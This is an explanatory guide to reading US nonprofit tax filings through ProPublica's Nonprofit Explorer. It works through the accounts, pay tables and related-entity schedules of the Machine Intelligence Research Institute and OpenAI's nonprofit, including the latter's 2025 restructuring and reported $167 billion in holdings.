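# ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer as a source on the finances of OpenAI's nonprofit and AI safety organizations

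## How a tax filing reaches the database

Nonprofit Explorer is a free online database of the annual returns that US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, launched it in 2013 and still runs it. For most organizations that aren't very small, it shows each year's revenue, spending, assets, debts and pay for leading staff, with links to the returns.

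People who study AI use Nonprofit Explorer because several of the field's best-known organizations are charities or began as charities. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later created a company under it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) are research and advocacy groups that rely largely on donations. Charities don't have to file quarterly reports for investors, so a charity's tax return is often the most detailed public account of its finances.

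### Who files, and on which form

Amenabar (2026) explains in *How to Vet a Nonprofit Before You Donate* that a nonprofit exists to benefit the public, further a cause or, as with labor unions, support its members. It must spend its money on that mission and on its staff, and it typically answers to a board of directors rather than an owner or shareholders. Section 501(c) of the tax code exempts nonprofits from federal income tax and sorts them into 27 types. OpenAI's nonprofit, MIRI and CAIS are all 501(c)(3) organizations, the type for charitable, educational and scientific work, and their donors can deduct what they give. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby more freely, but gifts to it are generally not deductible.

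Most tax-exempt organizations must file some version of Form 990 every year, and federal law opens the completed form to public inspection, as The Journalist's Resource notes. According to Ballotpedia's *IRS Form 990*, the form helps government agencies enforce nonprofit laws and shows outsiders an organization's finances and sources of income. Anyone may also ask an organization directly for its last three returns, although ProPublica warns that not every organization complies.

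The version depends mostly on size. The IRS sets these thresholds:

| Form | Who files it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 990-N ("e-Postcard") | Gross receipts normally $50,000 or less | Notice that the organization still operates; no financial details |
| 990-EZ | Gross receipts under $200,000 and total assets under $500,000 | A short return |
| 990 | Any organization that reaches either limit: $200,000 in gross receipts or $500,000 in total assets | The full return, with schedules |
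| 990-PF | Every private foundation, whatever its size | The foundation's finances and every grant it paid |

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from a few sources, often one family or company. Churches don't have to file Form 990.

ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* gives the same three dollar figures but simplifies the rules. It refers to revenue where the IRS uses gross receipts, the total received before subtracting any costs. It also describes the 990-EZ as compulsory for mid-sized filers, though the IRS lets them file the full form instead. These details matter in unusual cases. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, the database's page on OpenAI's nonprofit, lists revenue of only $11,728 for 2021, which looks low enough for the postcard. But the nonprofit filed the full Form 990. Its receipts were not "normally" that low, since it had taken in about $3.5 million the year before,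 and it held almost $20 million in assets.

That full form has a core of numbered parts and a set of lettered attachments, called schedules, that cover particular subjects in more detail. In the core, Part III describes the organization's programs and their cost, Part VII lists the pay of leaders and top earners, and Parts VIII, IX and X report revenue, expenses and the balance sheet. Schedule A explains why the organization counts as a public charity, C covers politics and lobbying, D adds detail to the financial statements, and F covers activities abroad. The most useful schedules for following money are I (grants paid), J (pay), L (transactions with insiders and their families) and R (related organizations, such as a company that the nonprofit controls). Schedule O contains written explanations of answers given elsewhere. Schedule B lists contributors, but the IRS left donor information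 out when it began publishing machine-readable returns in 2016.

### From the end of the year to the page

An organization whose fiscal year is the calendar year 2025 must file its Form 990 by May 15, 2026. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* sets the deadline at the 15th day of the fifth month after the fiscal year ends. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends it by six months, to November 15. That is a Sunday in 2026, and the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* moves weekend deadlines to the next business day. The organization can therefore file ten and a half months after its fiscal year ended and still be on time. For an organization whose fiscal year ends on June 30, the same steps are shifted by six months.

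The IRS processes the return and releases it in bulk with thousands of others, in files it updates monthly. The files are in XML, a text format that labels every entry on the form so that a program can find total revenue or a director's pay. ProPublica loads the new files, extracts the summary figures, builds a readable version of the return and adds the year to the organization's page. It then emails anyone subscribed to alerts for that organization.

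Nonprofit Explorer (Suozzo, Glassford and colleagues, 2013) published one recent return at most ten weeks after it was filed. *American Studio*, its page on a small nonprofit in Washington State, gives a filing date of September 22, 2026 for the 2025 return, which was on the page by November 30, eleven months after the fiscal year ended. At a similar pace, an organization that files in May would appear some five to seven months after its year ends, and one that uses the whole extension would appear after eleven to thirteen. OpenAI's nonprofit is among the later filers, judging by press coverage of its 2025 return, which Slashdot relayed in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That coverage dates from December 1, 2026, almost two years after any payment the nonprofit made in January 2025.

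These estimates assume that the IRS keeps releasing files, which it has not always done. In December 2022 ProPublica found the agency behind on nearly half a million records, some from as far back as 2020. The IRS had posted nonpublic forms by mistake, then did so again several months later. ProPublica reports that the agency blamed the error on a contractor. The IRS held back further releases while it reviewed its procedures. When releases resumed, ProPublica added about a million filings, most of them for fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

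Nothing comparable is visible for 2025 or 2026. The IRS download list had at least one batch for every month of 2025, including four for November, and by July 2026 it had one for each month from January to May. The American Studio return shows that files were still arriving in the fall. The monthly batches may still be missing some returns, though. If an organization's return seems overdue, the next place to look is the IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search.

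### Growth since 2013

Nonprofit Explorer was much smaller when it launched in May 2013. It covered 616,000 organizations, with summary figures from returns the IRS had processed in 2012, and included no private foundations, according to Price (2013), in *Reference*, a librarian's notice of the launch. That September, ProPublica added nearly 100,000 foundations and charitable trusts, and an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software request the data. Full returns were then mostly page images, which ProPublica obtained with help from Public.Resource.Org, a group that publishes government documents. A 2015 lawsuit by that group compelled the IRS to release electronically filed returns as XML, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer Update*, and the later search tools depend on those files. ProPublica added a search for people by name in March 2018, according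 to Price (2018), in *Research Tools*, and a full-text search of nearly 3 million returns in 2019. In 2023, three developers spent six months overhauling the site. They added email alerts and new filters, and ProPublica began extracting the summary figures itself instead of relying on the IRS's annual extracts.

Changes since then have been smaller. In December 2024, *Nonprofit Explorer Adds Powerful Tools to Help You Research Organizations’ Financials* (Suozzo, 2024) announced searches for organizations that auditors had flagged for serious financial or control deficiencies, and for those that had reported significant theft. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Nonprofit Explorer*, the database held 18 million filings and 1.9 million active nonprofits as of July 2025.

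### Searching by name, person, phrase or number

The search box has a mode for organizations, one for people and one for the text of filings. Each has a quirk worth knowing.

Nonprofit Explorer lists organizations under their names in IRS records, which may differ from the names they use in public. The most reliable way to find an organization is by its employer identification number (EIN), a nine-digit number that normally stays the same when the organization changes its name. The EIN of OpenAI's nonprofit is 81-0861541.

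Names appear as the filer typed them. OpenAI's returns list "Greg Brockman" in 2023 and "Gregory Brockman" in 2024, and the former director Tasha McCauley appears as "Mc Cauley", so it helps to search for more than one spelling. Users can then narrow the results by state or pay.

Users can search for a phrase anywhere in a return or in only one part of it. For example, searching Schedule I for an organization's name finds the filers that reported giving it a grant, which is the basic way to trace its funders. Users can also filter organizations by state, revenue, or answers on the form, such as whether they paid for first-class travel or reported conflicts of interest.

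The API is quicker for more than a handful of organizations. Its documentation, ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer API*, describes two methods. One searches organization names and cities and returns 25 matches at a time, with no financial data. The other takes an EIN without its hyphen, so a request for `organizations/810861541.json` returns OpenAI's profile and its filings in two lists. The first list, `filings_with_data`, has figures for each year, including total revenue (`totrevenue`), total expenses (`totfuncexpns`), assets and liabilities at year's end (`totassetsend` and `totliabend`), and 40 to 120 other fields that vary with the form. The second, `filings_without_data`, has only the period, the type of form and a link to a PDF. The API drops leading zeros from EINs, and it dates a filing by the month in which the fiscal year ended, so 202412 means the year to December 2024. Neither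 method searches the text of returns, so readers have to use the website to search for grants.

### What the summary leaves out

The figures at the top of each year on an organization's page are a selection of data extracted from its tax return. They cover the main sources of revenue, a few kinds of expense, the balance sheet totals and a table of pay. They can show whether an organization is growing or running down its reserves, but not whom it paid, what it owns or why a number changed.

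On OpenAI's page for 2023, the year its board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, eleven of the thirteen people in the pay table have "See Schedule O", or a shortened form of it, typed after their names. The extraction copied the note but not the schedule, so a reader has to open the full filing to find the explanation.

The link marked "View Filing" leads there, and a menu beside it lists the attached schedules. The menu shows that American Studio's return for 2024 includes Schedule I but its return for 2025 does not, which suggests that it made no grants in 2025 large enough to need reporting on that schedule.

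Older returns are harder to use. If an organization filed on paper, the IRS has only scanned pages without labeled fields, so ProPublica can offer a PDF but cannot include the return in its text search. When that search opened, only about two-thirds of recent filings were electronic. The gap has since narrowed because a 2019 law requires electronic filing for fiscal years ending after June 30, 2020, according to ProPublica. For earlier years, an empty search result is weak evidence that a grant or a name never appeared in a return. The text search also excludes anything the IRS released before 2011, so it does not cover MIRI's first decade.

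Amendments need the most care, because when an organization files a corrected return, the database may hold the old version, the new one or both. ProPublica said in 2023 that extracting its own data would let it correct a summary after an amendment. Organization pages nevertheless still carried a warning that an amended return "may not be reflected below". The page *Secure Florida's Future Inc* (Suozzo, Glassford and colleagues, 2013) still had the warning in September 2026, but the American Studio page no longer had it by the end of November. ProPublica may now catch amendments more reliably, or it may only have tidied the wording. The pages still have a note that duplicate download links may indicate a resubmission or an amendment. The API keeps one record per organization and fiscal period, so it cannot show both an original return and its correction.

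When a year has two links to a Form 990, a reader can open both and look for the "Amended return" box near the top of the first page. When there is only one link, the reader can check whether net assets at the end of the year equal net assets a year earlier plus the year's net income, as they should unless something else changed them. OpenAI's extracted figures match to the dollar for every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2018. Its nonprofit had net assets of $7,129,835 at the end of 2017 and ran a deficit of $1,580,378 in 2018, which should have left $5,549,457. The page shows $2,172,385, about $3.4 million less. The difference may not reflect an amendment or a mistake, since changes in the value of investments and corrections to earlier years also alter net assets without being counted in income. A reader can look for the cause in Part XI of the full return, where the organization reconciles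 its net income with the change in its net assets.

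## Reading an organization's accounts and pay: MIRI

MIRI's finances are easier to follow than OpenAI's because MIRI has no company under it and publishes audited accounts, which readers can use to check many of the figures in its returns. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, and Nonprofit Explorer lists the returns for both names on one page, under EIN 58-2565917.

### The accounts since 2010

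ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* provides extracted data from 2010 onward. For 2001 to 2009 it has only the returns themselves, so a reader has to open each one and copy out the figures. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* goes back one year further, to 2000. In 2011, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, "SIAI - An Examination", drew on the early returns.

In the extracted data, "net income" means revenue minus expenses, so a negative figure is a deficit. These are the main years:

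| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net income | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $270,229 | $439,831 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,020,290 | $1,778,189 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $3,814,730 | $7,646,931 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | -$1,293,302 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $124,200 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $18,752,929 | $29,612,703 |
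| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | -$3,422,384 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | -$5,019,766 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | -$4,973,788 | $15,242,215 |

MIRI's spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019 and has stayed between $5 million and $8 million since. Its revenue has been much less steady, and the sources have changed. In 2011 almost 30% of revenue was program service revenue, meaning income from charging for its own activities. That income was almost gone by 2013, and from 2015 to 2020 donors supplied at least 95% of revenue every year. In 2024 donors gave $595,907, the lowest figure in the 15 years of extracted data. MIRI earned slightly more than that in interest and dividends on its savings.

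### What happened in 2021

The page lists contributions of $25,771,321 for 2021 and gives their share of revenue as "> 100%". The share is that high because MIRI lost $495,133 on assets it sold that year, which reduced total revenue to less than the contributions.

The public return omits donors' names, but MIRI publishes a list of people and groups that have given at least $500,000, without the amount each gave. The list begins with an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, and includes Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder.

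Schedule A of MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 covers five years of gifts. Its total for 2021 is only $5,307,865, about $20.5 million less than MIRI received that year. The IRS tells filers to leave out "unusual grants", meaning large and unexpected gifts that would distort the schedule's test of public support. One or a few such gifts therefore probably made up about four-fifths of MIRI's donations in 2021.

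Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a website that republishes data from the returns, shows $13,968,747 in net assets "with donor restrictions" at the end of 2021, meaning that donors had limited what MIRI could spend the money on, or when. This balance fell by $2.4 million in 2022, $2.6 million in 2023 and $2.8 million in 2024, then by $6.1 million in 2025, to almost nothing. That pattern would fit a gift that MIRI could spend in yearly portions until 2025, when the rest became available.

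MIRI uses accrual accounting, under which a restricted gift counts as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the money has to last for years. The deficits of 2022 to 2024 add up to $13.4 million, well below the 2021 surplus of $18.8 million. MIRI was mostly spending a windfall in those three years, though a reader who saw only those years might conclude that it had lost control of its budget. The fall in new donations is more worrying than the deficits.

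### A gap of $917,706

The check on OpenAI's net assets left an unexplained difference for 2018. The same check also leaves a difference for MIRI in 2023, but in this case the cause is available. MIRI had net assets of $23,759,962 at the end of 2022 and ran a deficit of $5,019,766 in 2023, which should have left $18,740,196. It reported $19,657,902, which is $917,706 more.

The full return lists such adjustments in Part XI. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives the amounts. By far the largest is $910,574 in unrealized gains, the rise in value of investments MIRI still held. Form 990 counts an investment gain as revenue only after a sale, but MIRI's balance sheet values investments at their current price.

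That leaves $7,132, which comes from the way the two documents treat expenses. MIRI had the free use of office space worth $224,584. Its auditors counted the space as revenue and also as a cost, whereas Form 990 leaves donated space out of both. Revenue on the return is therefore lower by the full $224,584, but expenses are lower by only $217,452. MIRI must have counted $7,132 of expenses on the return that the auditors did not, perhaps investment fees, which caused a similar difference in 2024. The whole calculation is:

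$18,740,196 + $910,574 + $224,584 − $217,452 = $19,657,902

The 2024 return is simpler. Part XI has one adjustment, $558,101 in unrealized gains, and it closes that year's gap to the dollar.

The same rule lowers revenue in the audited accounts when investments lose value. MIRI's investments lost about $2.4 million in value in 2022, so its audited accounts show total revenue of *minus* $490,936 for that year, while its return shows $1,906,891. Both figures are correct under their own rules, but anyone comparing MIRI's revenue over time, or with another organization's, should take all the numbers from the same kind of document.

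### How long the money would last

"Runway" is how long an organization could keep going on what it has. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives about two years for MIRI. Based on the 2024 return, MIRI's net assets of $15.2 million would last 2.3 years if it had no income and kept spending at the 2024 level, or 3.1 years if it kept running the 2024 deficit. The wiki's figure roughly matches the first, more pessimistic calculation.

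Neither calculation accounts for donor restrictions. At the end of 2024, only $8,990,523 of the net assets was unrestricted, enough for 1.4 years of expenses. The restrictions made little difference here because nearly all the restricted money became available the next year. They could matter a great deal for an organization whose gifts are tied to a particular project.

ProPublica's page on MIRI ends with 2024, but newer figures are available in MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*, dated July 15, 2026. According to the audit, MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, took in $4.58 million and ended the year with net assets of $12.4 million. MIRI signed its 2024 return on November 7, 2025, so its 2025 return could easily become available four months or more after the audit.

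With no further income, that would last 1.6 years at the 2025 rate of spending, or until about August 2027. At the 2025 deficit, it would last four years. The estimates are further apart than before because income more than doubled. However, $1.79 million of that income was investment returns, which MIRI cannot count on every year. Excluding those returns from the deficit estimate gives 2.5 years, which is probably the most useful of the three figures, though it assumes that donations and book sales stay at their 2025 levels.

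It also assumes that MIRI's spending stays about the same, but MIRI has been changing what it spends money on. Research cost $5.1 million in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2025. Outreach went from $0.9 million to $3.8 million, and advertising from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025. Nonprofit Explorer's summary has no such breakdown, but Part III of the full return does.

### Who appears in the pay table

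Part VII of Form 990 requires an organization to list every current officer, director and trustee, including those it pays nothing. It must also list its "key employees", a term the IRS uses only for people who earn more than $150,000 and have real authority over the organization or a large part of it. It must add the five best-paid other employees if they received more than $100,000. Former officers and employees stay on the list if they received more than $100,000, and former directors if they received more than $10,000 for that role.

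A well-paid person can therefore be missing from MIRI's list. In 2022 the lowest-paid of the five other employees listed was Evan Hubinger, at $149,922, so a colleague earning $149,000 would not have appeared. For 2024 MIRI reported that 15 people had received more than $100,000, but only 11 of the people it named had reportable pay that high.

Nonprofit Explorer shows three columns of pay:

- "Compensation" is what the organization itself paid and reported to the IRS on a W-2 form (for employees) or a 1099 (for contractors).
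- "Related" is the same kind of pay from related organizations. MIRI has zeros here throughout.
- "Other" is an estimate of everything else, such as retirement contributions and health insurance.

The pay figures cover the calendar year that ended during the organization's fiscal year. MIRI's fiscal year is the calendar year, so its pay figures and accounts cover the same period. If an organization's fiscal year ends in June, its pay figures are six months older than its accounts.

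Readers who look only at the compensation column can misjudge how much someone was paid. In 2024 the researcher Scott Garrabrant had $296,735 in compensation and another $222,834 under "Other", for a total of $519,569. The chief financial officer, Jimmy Rintjema, had $0 in compensation and $117,221 under "Other". The same $117,221 appears in Schedule F, which covers foreign activities, as the cost of one contractor elsewhere in North America who handled bookkeeping, human resources and government filings. Rintjema's "Other" amount was therefore almost certainly fees, not benefits.

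Schedule J gives more detail on anyone whose total is above $150,000, including how much was salary and how much bonus. It is also useful for checking the figures in Part VII. For 2024, Part VII lists $10,635 in other compensation for MIRI's president, Nate Soares, but Schedule J lists $30,635. The lower number is close to what he received in earlier years, so the higher one may be a typing error.

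### Did executive pay more than double?

On Nonprofit Explorer, MIRI's executive compensation rose from $1,312,328 in 2023 to $3,132,826 in 2024, while other salaries and wages fell from $2,810,326 to $1,173,478. The two lines combined rose by only about 4%, so most of the apparent increase in executive compensation must be money that moved from one line to the other.

The pay table supports this. The 2023 executive figure matches, to within a dollar, the combined compensation of five people: the chair, the president, the chief executive, his deputy and one research fellow, Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein was not an officer, but Lucido's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a website that republishes pay data, lists a research fellow with matching pay that year as a "key employee", and key employees belong on the executive line. In 2024 the same five people received $1,513,779, which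 was 15% more than in 2023 but less than half of the new total.

MIRI probably counted more of its staff as key employees in 2024. Its table for that year names seven people who were not officers or directors, and no more than five of them can be listed only because they were well paid. The others must be key employees or former staff. But this doesn't fully explain the executive line. Compensation for everyone in the table totals $2,727,472, about $405,000 less than that line, so the line must include some benefits or something else not identified in the return.

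Going back another year makes the comparison worse, because the 2022 figure of $536,744 equals what three officers received including benefits, which the 2023 figure leaves out. A chart of MIRI's executive compensation would show almost sixfold growth over two years in which total salaries rose by about 22%. The sum of the two salary lines is much safer to use, and the pay of named individuals is even safer.

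### Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and chairs its board, did receive a large raise. His pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, not counting benefits of about $10,000 to $12,000 a year. It had grown slowly until then, from $103,120 in 2014. MIRI entered the $599,970 as a single amount in Schedule J for 2024, which suggests an ordinary salary rather than a one-time bonus.

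This is high by the usual standards of charities. Civic Intelligence ranks MIRI's top pay above that of 93% of nonprofits of similar size and puts it at 39.9% of revenue. The share of revenue looks worse than it is because MIRI was living on money it had received in 2021. Yudkowsky's pay and benefits were 9.4% of expenses. The ranking is a better reason for concern, although it compares MIRI with charities of every kind, few of which compete with AI companies for staff. MIRI had also paid this much in 2021, when Edward Kmett, an employee who was not an officer, received $599,902.

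The timing is harder to defend on the financial figures alone, because Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, when MIRI ran the largest deficit in its extracted data. He also sits on the board that sets his pay. According to Schedule O of MIRI's 2024 return, the board looked at industry salary comparisons, then discussed and voted on the pay of officers and directors, and anyone with a conflict of interest stayed out of both steps. Three of the five voting members were independent. This description doesn't include the board's reasons for choosing about $600,000.

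In its 2022 return, MIRI said that it compared pay with similar positions at similar organizations, and by 2024 it referred to "industry" data. The change may mean that the board had begun to compare Yudkowsky with researchers at AI companies instead of the heads of small charities, which would lead to a much higher salary. But different firms prepared the two returns, so the new phrase may just be the second firm's wording.

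## Reading a nonprofit that controls a company: OpenAI

MIRI's returns cover nearly all of its work. OpenAI's did too until 2019, when the nonprofit moved its research into a company it controlled, which files no Form 990. The company later released ChatGPT, while the nonprofit's page on Nonprofit Explorer came to look like a small grantmaker's.

### The record from 2016 to 2025

The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from ProPublica, and those for 2025 from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

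| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Total assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $11,237,676 | $2,662,055 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $28,668,228 | $10,488,224 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $51,549,009 | $25,926,281 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 | $31,040,138 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $12,990,543 | $21,376,567 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1,389,564 | $19,976,363 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1,294,149 | $18,795,584 |
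| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $2,866,846 | $22,678,253 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7,775,308 | $14,665,036 |
| 2025 | – | Grants of about $41 million | About $167 billion in equity and share rights |

Contributions for 2016 to 2019 add up to $130.5 million, the same figure OpenAI's web page about its structure gives for donations to its nonprofit. The two match only if OpenAI's total ends in 2019, because the returns show another $7.7 million from 2020 to 2024, nearly all of it in 2020 and 2023.

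The nonprofit's expenses fell by 94% in 2019. This page covers only the nonprofit, so a reader who thought it covered all of OpenAI would conclude that OpenAI had almost shut down.

### How the research left the returns

In 2019 OpenAI set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors. According to OpenAI's 2020 return, the nonprofit contributed assets to the partnership and controlled it through its general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, and the limited partners have a financial stake but don't run it. The nonprofit owned the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, while investors and employees were limited partners. According to OpenAI's announcement of the partnership, they had to sign agreements putting the company's obligation to its charter ahead of their financial stakes. The nonprofit could therefore control the company without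 owning much of it.

The 2019 pay table shows the move in progress. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, received $216,667 from the nonprofit and $250,265 from related organizations. The nonprofit's debts fell from $23.8 million to $0.3 million during the year, presumably because it paid them off or the partnership took them over. The nonprofit kept most of that year's donations and ended 2019 with $28.8 million in cash and savings.

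For 2019, the page also lists "other salaries and wages" of *minus* $1,264,221. The nonprofit paid nine people in the table a total of $1.15 million that year, so the negative figure can't be what staff earned. The most likely explanation is that the nonprofit shared staff and offices with the partnership, and subtracted the partnership's repayments from its own costs instead of counting them as revenue.

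The 2020 return supports this explanation. Schedule R lists $3,887,133 in reimbursements from OpenAI LP, the sum of $3,195,448 for shared facilities and other assets and $691,685 for shared employees. The nonprofit's total revenue that year was $3,481,784, so it can't have included the reimbursements. The two salary lines also look too low. They add up to $613,861, but the pay table lists seven people who received a total of $1,040,603 from the nonprofit.

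A salary line can fall below zero if repayments exceed the wages recorded there, for example because some repayments cover benefits or the previous year's pay. Total staff costs for 2019, including benefits and payroll taxes, were still positive at $615,645.

The expenses in the table therefore probably exclude the share the company paid. They also depend heavily on single grants. In 2020, one grant to a charity called UBI Charitable made up $10 million of the $13 million in expenses.

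### What Schedule R shows about the company

Form 990 covers the organization that files it, not the companies it controls. The company's revenue would appear on the nonprofit's return only if some of it reached the nonprofit, as a dividend or as a partner's share of profits. OpenAI's 2024 return reports no dividends from related organizations. The nonprofit also received no share of the partnerships' income or losses that year, because OpenAI had designed the structure so that the company's activities would not flow through to the nonprofit. The return therefore omits income from ChatGPT, the cost of training models and the company's losses.

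Schedule R shows which entities exist and who controls them. In 2020 it listed OpenAI GP LLC, one partnership, and one corporation. By 2024 it listed three partnerships and nine corporations, including new subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, and Canada. The columns for the nonprofit's share of income, share of assets, and percentage ownership are blank for all twelve.

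OpenAI's returns also list some dealings between the nonprofit and the company. The amount for shared employees fell from $691,685 in 2020 to $211,009 in 2021, according to OpenAI's *Schedule R (Form 990)* for 2021, and to $62,675 in its 2023 return. The nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020 and one in 2024. For 2024, the nonprofit answered "yes" to three kinds of dealings with related organizations but listed no amounts. The form requires amounts only for certain transactions above set thresholds, so the blank table doesn't mean no money moved.

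MIRI's audits filled in much of what its returns left out, but OpenAI publishes no equivalent. According to its 2023 return, the nonprofit was included in consolidated audited accounts, so such accounts existed. In its 2021 return, OpenAI offered its governing documents and financial statements on request, but by 2023 it made no documents public "except as required by law". An outside accountant checked the nonprofit's own statements for 2024, but less thoroughly than in an audit.

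### A controlling interest worth almost nothing on paper

At the end of 2024 the nonprofit controlled one of the world's most valuable private companies and reported total assets of $14.7 million, of which $14.1 million was cash. The three lines for investments were all zero. The remaining $576,063 consisted of intangible and "other" assets, so the nonprofit can't have valued its interest in the company at more than that in its accounts. It may have valued the interest at nothing, since a year earlier "other assets" had consisted entirely of money owed by an affiliate.

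This was possible because the balance sheet didn't show an estimate of what the interest would sell for. According to Schedule R, the nonprofit had a "small investment interest" in return for the assets it first contributed. Those assets probably had a low book value, since the nonprofit's net assets were $2.2 million at the end of 2018. Years of research had added few assets to the balance sheet because US accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense.

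The nonprofit had a second, potentially much larger claim. The partnership agreements capped the profits of investors and employees, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This claim had no market price and would pay nothing until profits reached the caps. It could have been worth a great deal or nothing, and the balance sheet doesn't show which. The $14.7 million is a good measure of what the nonprofit could spend in 2025 without new money, but not of its wealth.

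### The $167 billion return

The New York Times obtained the nonprofit's 2025 return and reported on it in the December 1, 2026 article that Slashdot relayed. The nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, valued its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes divides this into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The total is more than 11,000 times the assets the nonprofit reported a year earlier.

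The coverage is extensive but relies on few sources. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, traces the figure to a single independent report in the Times.

The jump came mainly from the October 2025 restructuring. The operating company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The foundation kept control, gave up its claim on profits above the caps, and received ordinary shares, about 26% of the company according to OpenAI's announcement. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

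Shares in OpenAI are much easier to value than a claim on distant profits, because investors regularly buy and sell them at known prices. If the foundation still held 26% at the end of the year, $140.2 billion implies that the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The accounts probably changed from recording roughly what the nonprofit had put in to recording what its shares would sell for. Much of the $167 billion was therefore wealth that had built up over several earlier years, when the returns showed almost none of it.

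The full return should show how the foundation did this. Part VII of Schedule D requires a filer with large holdings of unlisted securities to state whether it valued them at cost or at market value. The increase must also appear either as revenue in Part VIII of the main form or as an adjustment to net assets in Part XI. If it is in Part VIII, Nonprofit Explorer's summary could show revenue of more than $100 billion for a year in which the foundation received a tiny fraction of that in cash.

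The returns can't show whether the exchange was fair to the charity, because the nonprofit's accounts never included a value for its old claim on excess profits. Critics who think the foundation gave up too much and defenders who point to the $167 billion both need evidence from other sources.

The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the Times report. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, over five times the $7.6 million it gave in 2024 but only 0.025% of its holdings. OpenAI's nonprofit filed as a public charity in 2024, and public charities have no minimum payout. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would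 be more than $8 billion for a foundation of this size.

A low payout is easier to understand for 2025 than for later years, because the foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended and can't make grants from them without selling them, borrowing against them or giving them away. Even the $41 million was nearly three times the cash it had at the start of the year, so it must have raised more cash. 金融界 also reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months before December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars. Most of that should appear in the 2026 return.

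The 2025 return probably isn't on Nonprofit Explorer yet. OpenAI signed its 2024 return on November 17, 2025, and ProPublica's page included it by January 2026. With a similar delay, the 2025 return would appear in about January 2027. In January 2026 the page still used the nonprofit's old name, "Openai Inc".

### Pay from the nonprofit and pay from the company

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, received $1.9 million in 2016, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, received $65,638 in 2024. The two figures appear on the same page but measure different things.

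Sutskever's pay came from the nonprofit, which was then his employer, and made up about a sixth of its expenses. Altman's came entirely from related organizations, along with $48,036 in "other" compensation. In total, the nonprofit paid the people in the 2024 table $12,933 and related organizations paid them $1,551,673, so a reader who looked only at the first column would miss over 99% of the reported pay.

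Even the "related" column leaves out what may be the largest part of some people's pay. Schedule J for 2024 reports that three people in the pay table took part in an arrangement involving "profits interests", which are rights to a share of a partnership's future growth. These interests would pay nothing if the partnership closed on the day it granted them, so their official value that day is $0. The recipient usually owes no tax on them then, and they don't appear as pay on a W-2, but they could later be worth many times a salary. Schedule J doesn't name the three people, so readers can't tell from it whether Altman was one of them.

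The 2024 table also shows that eight directors other than Altman received a total of $971,226, all from related organizations, although the return lists them as working about five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for the company. The return counts eight of the nine voting directors as independent, which is consistent with the IRS definition because it allows reasonable pay for serving on a board. Still, the company paid the people whose job was to oversee it on the charity's behalf. In 2023 the directors who weren't also executives or researchers received nothing.

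### The missing word "safely"

Organizations briefly describe their missions on Form 990. In its 2023 return, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In a 2026 article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, treated the removal of "safely" as a significant shift, made while OpenAI was becoming a more conventional business with investors to satisfy.

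OpenAI did drop the word "safely", but there are good reasons not to read much into that. The new sentence closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also lacks "safely", so OpenAI may simply have replaced an unusual version with its standard one. The 2020 statement didn't include the word either, although it did mention building "safe AI technology". And the 2024 return still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity", in a longer description of the year's work that also covers a new safety committee and alignment research.

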